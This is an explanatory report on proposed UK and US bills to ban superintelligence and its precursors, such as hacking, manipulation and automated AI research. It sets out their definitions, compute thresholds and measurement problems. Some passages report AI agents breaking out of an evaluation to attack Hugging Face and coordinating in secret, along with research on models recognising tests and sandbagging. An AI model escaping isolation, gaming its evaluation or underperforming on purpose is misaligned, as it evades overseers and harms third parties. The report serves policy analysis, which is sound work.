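# Mandatory compliance regimes for developers of AI systems with precursor capabilities to superintelligence

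## What is a mandatory compliance regime, and why aim one at precursors to superintelligence?

A mandatory compliance regime places legal duties on people who do something risky. It includes a body that sets the detailed rules, a way to check compliance, and penalties for breaking the rules. Airlines, nuclear operators and drug makers have worked under such regimes for decades. Developers of advanced AI mostly have not, though California and the European Union now require the largest of them to document their safety measures and report serious incidents. In September 2026, legislators in the UK and the US introduced bills that go much further. Both would ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most tasks, and would restrict work that falls well short of superintelligence but might lead to it.

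The UK bill uses "precursor" for a capability, resource or research aim that the law treats as a step towards superintelligence, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or large amounts of computing power. The developers who come closest to having these precursors build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, uses "frontier AI" for the capabilities of the latest models under development. The models that count as frontier therefore change as new ones are developed, whereas the threshold for superintelligence is meant to stay fixed, at least in theory.

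### Superintelligence as a legal term

A legal definition of superintelligence as AI that "greatly exceeds human ability" would be hard for a prosecutor to use. Members of the House of Lords heard in January 2026 that both the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it were still debated, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

The UK bill was drafted to cover AI systems based on their power over the state, without comparing them to human intelligence. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the text with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, as it explains in *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers any AI system that can seriously damage UK security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed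 forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A system that out-reasoned every living mathematician would not meet this test on that ground alone. (Section numbers here refer to that published draft. The bill before Parliament has a shorter title and may have different wording.)

The American sponsors propose a broader ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders dated 3 September, describes a ban on systems that surpass human intelligence or could overthrow human governments, and on systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". A model could plausibly subvert shutdown commands without being superintelligent in any ordinary sense, so the US ban would cover some of the systems that the UK draft would handle separately, as precursors.

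### Statutes, delegated rules and guidance

Regimes like these have layers of statute, regulations and guidance, and section 12 of the UK draft uses all three. It requires a company that rents out AI chips to tell the Home Secretary if it knows or suspects that a customer is using them for an offence under the Act. That duty is in the statute itself, which Parliament passes and normally only Parliament can change. If the Home Secretary has designated the company as a regulated provider, it must also file regular returns on its capacity and its biggest customers. Regulations, which a minister makes under powers the statute grants, set how often the company files and in what form. The American equivalents are called rules, and agencies usually make them after publishing a proposal and taking comments. The Home Secretary must also publish guidance on the signs that should make a provider suspicious.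 Guidance helps people comply, but departing from it is not in itself an offence.

Each step down makes the text quicker to change and leaves less of it for legislators to review. AI changes fast, so drafters will naturally move detail to lower levels, and the UK draft moves a lot of it. Under section 5, a skill counts as a precursor only once regulations specify it, so the Act could be in force before its controls on precursor skills cover any skills.

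### Disclosure, conditional permission and prevention

Lawmakers who want to control a dangerous technology can choose among three broad models, and most real regimes borrow from more than one.

The lightest kind of regime requires only disclosure. The developer must publish its safety plans and report what goes wrong, but it still decides whether to build and release a system. A regulator who thinks the plans are poor may have no power to stop the project.

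Conditional permission gives that decision to the regulator. Applicants must show that what they propose is safe enough before they go ahead, and if they succeed, they get permission. They often use a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators approve new airliners, reactors and medicines this way.

Under prevention, the law forbids building the system or improving the capability, however careful the developer is. Developers cannot apply for permission. The international ban on chemical weapons works like this.

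The UK draft belongs mainly under prevention. Section 7 makes it an offence to develop superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, and a person accused of doing so intentionally cannot plead good purposes or compliance with a voluntary code. Section 14 bans work towards automated AI research, meaning AI systems that carry out AI research and development with little human direction. The stated purpose of the precautions in section 13 is to avoid material improvements in precursor skills, not to make improved skills safe. Under section 8, a court deciding whether a developer was reckless must consider any extra precautions the developer took, except those meant to manage the risks of a superintelligent system rather than prevent one, so even excellent containment would not count in the developer's favour. The draft also includes some disclosure, through chip suppliers' returns, to support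 the ban.

The US ban bill combines prevention with conditional permission. As Sen. Bernie Sanders described it, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Developers could then presumably continue if their models passed review. Sanders gave this description nearly three weeks before the bill was unveiled, so details may have changed.

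### Why act on precursors?

If a law bans only superintelligence, the authorities may be unable to enforce it by the time it applies. Under the UK definition, a system qualifies when it can defeat the army, the police and the government, which would have to enforce the ban. The law therefore has to apply to something that appears earlier and that somebody can observe.

This argument needs a small qualification, because a ban can also punish attempts. But then prosecutors have to prove intent, and a team building a better coding assistant does not intend to build superintelligence, even if its work leads there. The UK draft deals with this by also covering recklessness and using precursors as evidence of it. If someone's activities have led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, section 8 presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or contributing to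 its development. Prosecutors would still have to show that the person handled the risk unreasonably, but they would no longer need to wait until superintelligence exists.

This approach rests on several premises, some stronger than others. One is that nobody could reliably control a superintelligent system after building it. Pinsent Masons quotes Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the UK bill, as telling the Commons that "no company, government or individual knows how" to do so. Another is that superintelligence would arrive through intermediate stages. If a single training run could turn a harmless model into an uncontrollable one, regulators would have no dangerous skills to detect along the way, and the law could be based on little except computing power.

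The argument also assumes that holding back precursors holds back superintelligence. That seems reasonable for computing power, which is an input, and for automated AI research, which could speed up everything else. It's less certain for skills. The draft lists them because growing proficiency is a sign that superintelligence is getting close, but suppressing the sign doesn't necessarily stop the progress behind it. A developer could remove every hacking manual from its training data and still end up with a model whose general reasoning keeps improving. Section 13 seems meant to address this, since it also requires precautions about other capabilities that could transfer to the listed skills. Read broadly, though, that requirement could cover general reasoning itself, which is most of what frontier developers are trying to improve.

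The most contested premise is that people can recognise precursors in time. Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits their bill would ban. The sponsors could answer that this is why they are in a hurry. But if Schlangen is right, it is too late to keep those traits from appearing, though the law can still stop them from growing. To do that, a regulator needs to measure how much of a capability a system has, which is much harder than noticing that it has some.

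### From licensing proposals to bans

The idea that AI developers should need permission predates both bills. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) discussed licences as one way to enforce safety standards for the most capable models. In September senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework centred on a licensing body. Congress did not enact any of these proposals.

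Companies then wrote their own voluntary frameworks, with tests for dangerous capabilities and promises about what they would do if a model failed. Senator Bernie Sanders has quoted several of these promises, including Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology advanced faster than its safeguards, and later commitments by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development". The frameworks resemble conditional permission, except that each company acts as its own regulator. Sanders and his co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, presented their bill as a way to make the companies keep these promises.

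In Britain, the campaign reached Parliament. On 29 January 2026, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have created a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

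### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the outside world, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

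The American sponsors centred their case on this, although their release doesn't name Hugging Face. Sen. Bernie Sanders wrote that more than 1,000 agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, including "We should obey collective", and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. After an autonomous AI hack, Sobel similarly warned in PoliticsHome that without action it would be "just the first of many incidents". He also conceded that a kill switch has limits and does not settle what to do about superintelligence.

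The incident is mixed evidence for regulating precursors. Independent hacking is on the UK draft's list of precursor skills, and an outside body was able to document it in models well short of superintelligence. That helps the claim that precursors are observable, but the two weeks weaken the claim that anyone will observe them in time. The incident also happened during a hacking test, so OpenAI was already measuring the skill but missed the agents using it on a real target. A regime that required only capability tests could have flagged these models without preventing the break-in.

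### Where the two bills stand

Sobel introduced the UK bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech proposing a new law. The government declined to support it. However, Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to change the government's position. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, gave 13 November as the date for second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles.

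UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists the bill twelfth on the agenda for that Friday. The agenda doesn't show whether the bill was debated, but a debate from that far down the list would have been surprising. Bills that the House doesn't reach can still pass second reading without debate if nobody objects, but somebody usually does. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 14th March 2025* (2025) shows one bill after another being moved to a later Friday after a shout of "Object". Parallel Parliament considers backbench bills unlikely to get any further without a high place on the list or unanimous consent. Sobel's bill was low on the list, and unanimous consent was unlikely because the government opposed it.

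The US bill, S. 5493, has no better prospects. Sanders and Casar unveiled it on 23 September, and it would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Pinsent Masons had already judged it unlikely to gain traction because it ran against the pro-development agenda of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

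## Which capabilities count as precursors, and can they be measured?

A law aimed at precursors needs a list of them and a way to tell when a developer has one. The UK draft bill has three classes of precursor, which require different kinds of evidence. An inspector can count chips or read a lab's project plans, but has to test a model to find out how well it hacks. The US ban bill has a single list of traits and apparently sets no minimum level for most of them.

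### The UK draft: resources, skills and accelerants

Section 4 of ControlAI's draft defines a precursor resource as something measurable by quantity, capacity or throughput that is an essential input to a process contributing materially to superintelligence. The Home Secretary must also specify the resource in regulations, and is required to specify compute. The draft defines compute as the capacity to run calculations on chips and systems designed or configured mainly to speed up AI work. This excludes an ordinary office server but probably includes a rack of gaming graphics cards set up to train models. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so it doesn't by itself distinguish a university lab from OpenAI.

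Section 5 covers skills. A skill qualifies if growing proficiency is reasonably regarded as a sign that superintelligence is near, and if regulations specify it. The Home Secretary must specify four:

- **Cyberattack:** independently gaining unauthorised access to computer systems, networks or digital infrastructure.
- **Human manipulation:** independently persuading or deceiving people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, or to damage public safety, public health or national security.
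- **Acquiring money:** independently getting or controlling enough assets, credit or revenue to buy infrastructure, services or staff.
- **High-risk technology:** independently designing, making, modifying or procuring technology that poses a substantial risk to public safety or national security.

The manipulation skill has two limits. Harmful actions don't include expression protected by Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, so talking someone into an opinion isn't covered. The skill must also not be "materially limited by the nature of the action", which seems meant to exclude a system that can talk people into only one sort of thing. The technology skill is defined more loosely. Its examples include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but also vehicles and robots capable of causing physical harm. Read literally, it might cover a system that could design an ordinary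 van by itself.

Section 6 covers accelerants, which are scientific or technological objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible if achieved. The Home Secretary must specify automated AI research as an accelerant, which the draft says includes choosing hypotheses and designs, building and testing AI systems, generating training data, designing reward mechanisms, running whole research workflows, and designing or making AI hardware. Because accelerants are objectives, a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone had achieved one, and a research plan and some emails could be enough evidence.

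Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose a stricter version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would stop any research that advances towards superintelligence, whether people or machines do it. They would also stop research that makes the agreement harder to verify, presumably including ways of training large models on scattered hardware that inspectors can't find. The UK draft has no equivalent, although the Home Secretary could add more accelerants later.

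### "Independently", "material autonomy" and "material" improvement

Three phrases do most of the work in the UK draft.

Each of the four skills counts only if the system can exercise it independently. Under section 5(4), a system acts independently if a person's involvement is nominal, is limited to supplying resources, access or labour at the system's direction, or otherwise falls short of meaningful control over the steps that matter. The test depends on what the system could do, so a company can't avoid it by keeping an engineer involved in practice. It may also cover a chatbot that guides a novice through making a pathogen, since the novice is following the system's directions. Help that the same chatbot gives an experienced virologist would not count, because the virologist is still in control, even though the virologist is more likely to succeed.

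In automated AI research, a system has "material autonomy" under section 6(3) if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A lab could therefore use AI very heavily and stay within the law by having people sign off each stage. How carefully they must review the work is unclear. A researcher who clicks "approve" on forty experiment plans in one morning has arguably approved them all. Section 5 disregards "nominal or perfunctory" involvement, but section 6 has no such wording, so a defence lawyer could argue that perfunctory approval is enough under section 6. The subsection that defines material autonomy also mistakenly refers to itself instead of the subsection before it.

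The third phrase concerns improvement in a skill, which section 13(2) treats as "material" if someone with relevant expertise, on the evidence reasonably available at the time, would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. The draft does not settle what to compare the system with. "The AI system's capacity" suggests an earlier state of the same system, but developers often train a new model from scratch, so the only earlier state is an untrained network that can do nothing. If the comparison is with the developer's previous model, a small company's huge improvement would count as material even if its new model were years behind the frontier. If it is with the best model in the world, every other developer could catch up with the leader without making a material improvement. A developer could also release ten updates that each fall short of a meaningful increase but together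 amount to a large one.

Regulations can prescribe tests and thresholds, but a court can treat the results only as evidence of a material improvement, not as conclusive proof. A court could therefore still find a material improvement when a developer scores below the threshold, and a developer that scores above it can still argue that there was none.

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that the law should impose liability for concrete precursor states with precise thresholds, as nuclear treaties do, instead of banning an outcome such as human extinction. The UK definition of superintelligence is close to an outcome definition, and of the three classes that are supposed to make up for this, only compute could easily have a precise threshold. There is a reason to stay vague about skills, though, because developers will aim at any score that has legal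 force. A model can stay just under the threshold on the official hacking test while getting better at every kind of hacking the test leaves out.

### The six traits in the US bill

S. 5493 instead bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a term that covers whatever "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason. The bill names six such traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. The sixth is probably resisting shutdown, which the sponsors mention alongside hacking as a dangerous capability.

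The US and UK lists both include hacking, weapons, deception and automated research. The US list doesn't appear to include acquiring money, which is in the UK draft, and the UK draft has no equivalent of the US entry on resisting shutdown. The US weapons trait is wider because the word "uplift" covers a virologist who uses an AI assistant.

"Could lead to" is a very weak test because it specifies no probability or time limit. The UK draft's test is whether an accelerant would make superintelligence "significantly" more likely or feasible. If the six traits are only examples, "could lead to" might also cover long-term memory or skill at mathematics. If the list is complete, the phrase adds little. It also fits some of the traits badly. Automated research could plausibly lead to superintelligence, but a talent for deceiving people mostly makes a system more dangerous once it is capable for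 other reasons.

The test also depends on how superintelligence is defined, and accounts differ. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By the time they unveiled the bill, the definition was a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability or could plan and execute humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI roughly equal to people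 across most work. Brockman's remark therefore comes close to an admission that OpenAI had already built a banned system, but only under the "match" wording, which sets a much lower bar than "exceeds".

### How researchers and companies draw the line

Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, proposed a graded system in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024). They break a dangerous capability down into "precursory capabilities", each at some distance from a red line. As a model moves through successive zones towards the line, its developer shares information with government AI safety institutes, which handle it under increasing security. Section 5 of the UK draft similarly treats rising skill as a sign of proximity, but the response is very different. In the graded system, crossing into a new zone brings more reporting and scrutiny, so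 putting a model in the wrong zone has fairly minor consequences, whereas the same mistake by an evaluator under either bill could help send someone to prison.

AI companies have their own thresholds for automated AI research, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The 2025 editions used these:

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
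|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | AI progress speeds up so that one year brings two years' worth at the 2018–2024 average rate |
| OpenAI | The model is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The model is a superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
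| Google DeepMind | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost |

Most of these thresholds measure output, either how much work the AI does or how much faster research goes. The UK draft's test depends on who makes the decisions, so a developer can meet one kind of test without meeting the other. A lab whose staff approve every stage could make progress five times faster than in 2024, which would pass OpenAI's higher threshold, without pursuing automated AI research in the UK draft's sense. A graduate student who leaves an agent alone for a weekend to redesign a toy model could commit an offence under the UK draft while passing none of the company thresholds. The US wording is closer to the companies' thresholds, since "automate" and "greatly accelerate"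 both describe output, but only the companies try to define how much acceleration matters.

### Measuring acceleration and hacking

The best available measurement of AI speeding up AI research comes from the evaluator METR. In November 2026, it found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, as Reason reported.

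Suppose the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2. If AI accounts for more than half of the increase, AI use alone has raised the rate to between 1.5 and 2. It's debatable whether that "greatly" accelerates research, and it is well short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold. Anthropic's higher threshold also involves a doubling, but it isn't directly comparable because its baseline is 2018–2024 and it covers AI progress in general. Whether a doubling meets a threshold can therefore depend on the base years.

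Using this number in court raises deeper problems. Well-specified tasks have a clear measure of success, but much of research consists of working out what to try. Attributing the acceleration to AI requires estimating how fast Anthropic would have moved without it, even though the company's staff and computing power were also changing. And METR's figure is for a company, whereas the US ban applies to a system that displays the trait, so a prosecutor would have to identify which of Anthropic's models was responsible.

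Hacking is easier to measure, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted vulnerabilities, and both models did original security research to get through. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

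This is about as clear as such evidence gets. The models worked unaided, which satisfies "independently", and few experts would deny that going from no successes to success in every completed run is a meaningful increase. However, the task was easier because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards. That makes sense for measuring a skill, but neither bill makes clear whether "the system" means the model without safeguards or the product with them.

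The result also makes the test much less useful. When two models succeed every time, the success rate can't show whether the newer one is better, and a law about material improvement depends on that comparison. The institute could compare costs or speeds, or build a harder range, but evaluators would have to keep doing this indefinitely. If a regulator fell behind, its official test would show no improvement even if newer models were better.

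The other skills in the UK draft are harder to test. Evaluators can't ethically find out whether a model can talk real people into seriously harming themselves, so they measure milder persuasion and extrapolate. They test knowledge of weapons with questions and partial tasks, and skill at making money largely in simulated businesses. The draft gives the four skills equal status, but a prosecutor would have much better evidence for the first than for the rest.

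### When the model knows it is a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Recognising a test doesn't mean a model will underperform on it, but *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that models could, when prompted, do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping up their general scores.

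Models can also underperform because testers failed to draw out their full abilities, which evaluators call weak elicitation. A model that fails at hacking in a bare chat window may succeed once it has a command line, a way to keep notes and fifty attempts. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson et al. surveyed such additions and found that most improved benchmark results more than using five times the training compute would have. Fine-tuning, the most expensive kind, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

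Both effects mean that a test can show that a model has a skill but not that it lacks one. Under the UK draft, a developer whose new model underperforms will seem to have made no material improvement, while a developer who tests an unchanged model with better tools will seem to have made a large one. Perhaps better tools should count as an improvement, since the model and its tools together are also a system. But then a small firm that builds a clever tool on top of somebody else's model might be the one that has improved a precursor skill.

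Incentives make this worse. Companies normally want their models to score well, but under either bill a high score on a test for precursor capabilities is evidence of a crime, and the developer usually knows best how to get one. The UK test relies on evidence "reasonably available" at the time, so a developer who tests half-heartedly leaves less of it. Section 25 of the draft offers a partial remedy: inspectors could run their own tests without the developer watching, which would make it harder to train a model for those tests. The inspectors would still need the skill to elicit the model's full capabilities.

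The sponsors' summary of the US bill applies the definition of superintelligence to a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" the relevant capabilities. A similar phrase for precursors would help regulators, who could then fine-tune a model for hacking, test it, and rely on the result. But the rule would also cover more models, because someone with a modest budget can fine-tune most capable open models to do something harmful.

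### A coding model under both bills

Suppose a company trains a model to write better software. The training data includes no hacking material, and the company never rewards the model for attacking anything. The new model is still much better at finding flaws in code. This is unsurprising, because understanding why a program works takes much the same knowledge as understanding how it fails.

Under the UK draft, the cyberattack precursor skill is gaining unauthorised access, so finding flaws is not enough. The model must also turn a flaw into a working attack and use it without meaningful human direction. If an evaluator gives the model ordinary tools and it gets into a test network that the previous version couldn't break into, it has the skill, and the improvement is probably material. How the company trained the model doesn't matter at this stage.

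Training matters more for the offence. Section 7(2) treats activities "designed to produce" a material improvement in a precursor skill as designed to facilitate superintelligence. The company designed its training to produce better code, so a charge of intentional development would probably fail. A security firm that deliberately trained a model to break into its clients' networks, so that the clients could fix the holes, would face a much greater risk of conviction, because good purposes are no defence to that charge.

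The coding company could still be charged with recklessness. Section 8(2) presumes a substantial risk because the company's work "resulted in" the improvement, whatever the aim. The case would then depend on whether the company had behaved reasonably, and especially on whether it had taken the precautions that regulations require. These must cover abilities that are likely to transfer to a precursor skill, and finding flaws is an obvious example. Ignoring the precautions would establish recklessness unless the company produced evidence to the contrary. The company would have a good defence if it had followed them, tested the model and stopped when it saw the results. If it had seen the results and trained a bigger version anyway, section 8(4) would require the court to take that into account.

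The US text, as Reason describes it, bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of the listed traits, and it counts use inside the company as deployment. A model that can hack into computers is banned even if no one shows that it improved on anything. A model that can't hack may still be banned if it codes well enough, because AI developers write a great deal of code and such a model could "greatly accelerate" their research. The UK draft would let developers use the model this way if people approved each material stage.

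### Does the US bill already cover today's models?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw models that frontier labs are developing now, if the sponsors' description of current models is right. In the press release announcing the bill, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both capabilities, and either one is enough for a model to be covered. Schlangen accepts that people could dispute whether METR's doubling amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. The ban would depend on what a model could do, with no need to show harm, and the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations.

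The sponsors would probably reply that they included systems with dangerous abilities deliberately. According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*, their announcement had already listed such systems alongside superintelligent ones. Casar also drew reporters' attention to the precursor ban when the bill came out. Under the summary from Sanders and Casar, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including unauthorised cyberattacks, which makes most sense if some systems already have them.

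As a reading of the text, the objection is stronger on hacking than on research. A press release is not a statute, and American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. A defendant could argue that to "automate" the process of AI research means to automate all of it, and that no current model does this while people still choose the projects. A similar argument would be harder to make about hacking. In cyber range results published twelve days after Schlangen's article, two OpenAI models broke into a hardened network with no human help. The defendant's best remaining argument is that a model with its safeguards on doesn't "display" the trait. That argument is difficult for OpenAI in particular because the Hugging Face break-in involved a real company's systems.

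If this is intended, it isn't careless, but it fits poorly with the rest of the bill. The pause on advanced AI is supposed to be temporary, but if the most capable models already have a banned trait, few of them could ever get approval, and the pause would effectively be permanent for general-purpose AI at the frontier. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. Sanders argued against letting companies make their products "even more advanced", which sounds like a case for freezing progress where it is, and a ban on possession goes further than that.

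A developer could comply by removing a model's dangerous capabilities, if that worked. It would have to remove the model's hacking ability but keep its programming ability, and the coding example suggests the two are closely connected. The developer would also need permission to hold the model while working on it. A ban on gains above a fixed level, or an exemption for existing models, would better match the sponsors' public argument.

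The UK draft avoids most of this objection because it targets improvements in skills, so a developer could keep a model that already hacks well. But a prosecutor could still argue that a model able to break into hardened networks for $168 could already seriously damage national security by circumventing the police or the intelligence services. On that reading, the model would be superintelligent under section 3. The natural reply is that Parliament meant something far more powerful, but the section sets no minimum for how much of the state a system must be able to defeat.

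Other drafters are working on the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed by Hamza Chaudhry in December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys systems that pose such threats, and would ban only the most dangerous outright. Casar may also be moving towards a narrower bill. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress and might win some Republican support. Such a bill would drop most of the list and keep the trait that is hardest to measure. Its drafters would also need to define recursive self-improvement, a term S. 5493 uses only once and never defines.

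## Which developers and suppliers would be covered?

California and New York aim their AI safety laws at a handful of very large companies, but the two superintelligence bills have no such limit. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, their bill would forbid any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence. The summary mentions no minimum size. Section 13 of the UK draft, which requires precautions against improving precursor skills, applies to anyone who develops an AI system.

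ControlAI's draft could cover a lot of people. Section 2 defines an AI system as any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers didn't fully specify in advance, which includes ChatGPT but also a spam filter that learns from its user's clicks. The spam filter's developer would have to rely on section 13(8), which requires regulations to keep each person's compliance burden in proportion to the risk that their work will materially improve a precursor skill. A spam filter is very unlikely to learn to break into networks, so its developer should have very little to do to comply.

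Proportionality is a sensible principle but hard to follow as an instruction, because a start-up needs to know before it begins training whether it must filter its data, and "in proportion to the risk" doesn't settle that. The Home Secretary would probably have to set thresholds in the regulations, based on training compute, money or measured capability, or designate developers by name. Proportionality also applies only to section 13, so the bans on developing superintelligence (section 7) and on automated AI research (section 14) cover a student as well as OpenAI.

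### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Its main attraction as a trigger is that developers can estimate it before they start. The usual formula for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the model. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only these "active" parameters count.

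Training a model with 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters on 3 × 10¹³ tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, calculated as six times the parameters times the tokens. Whether that exceeds the threshold depends on the law. The table gives the current thresholds in the EU and the two states, as set out in *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It also gives the much lower thresholds that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose in their draft international agreement.

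| Regime | Training compute | Other conditions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic tier | 10²³ | None | Technical documentation and a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, top tier | 10²⁵ | The EU's AI Office can also designate smaller models | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Developer had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year | Published safety framework and incident reporting |
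| MIRI draft agreement, lower line | 10²² | None | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft agreement, upper line | 10²⁴ | 10²³ for further training of existing models | Training is banned |

The example model would be in the EU's top tier but would not meet the California or New York thresholds. Its training compute would be 36 times the limit above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. They set that limit low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much compute as they would allow.

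The American threshold is only ten times higher than the EU's, but it covers far fewer models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ operations, all from xAI or OpenAI, and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These are outside estimates, since most developers keep their figures secret.

A developer's total also depends on what it has to count. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several open questions, including whether to count failed training runs and the computing power used to generate synthetic training data. The answers can determine whether a law covers a model. In the example, suppose that the later stages of training take a fifth of the total, the top of the paper's range. That brings the model to 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the American threshold. Suppose also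 that a larger model, with 10¹² active parameters, generated all of the training text, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. If synthetic data counts, this adds 6 × 10²⁵ operations and brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold.

Developers can also avoid a compute threshold by stopping training just below it, or by starting from somebody else's model and counting only their own additions. Another way is to distil a large model, which means training a small one to imitate its outputs. An early version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models by name, but the final text doesn't. CSIS suggests that legislators realised other techniques might also produce small, powerful models. The MIRI draft's separate limit on further training deals better with borrowed models, because it applies whatever the technique.

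### How efficiency gains weaken a fixed threshold

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the training of the company's Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of them had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The figure includes the later stages of training, so developers can't dismiss it as a result of which operations were counted.

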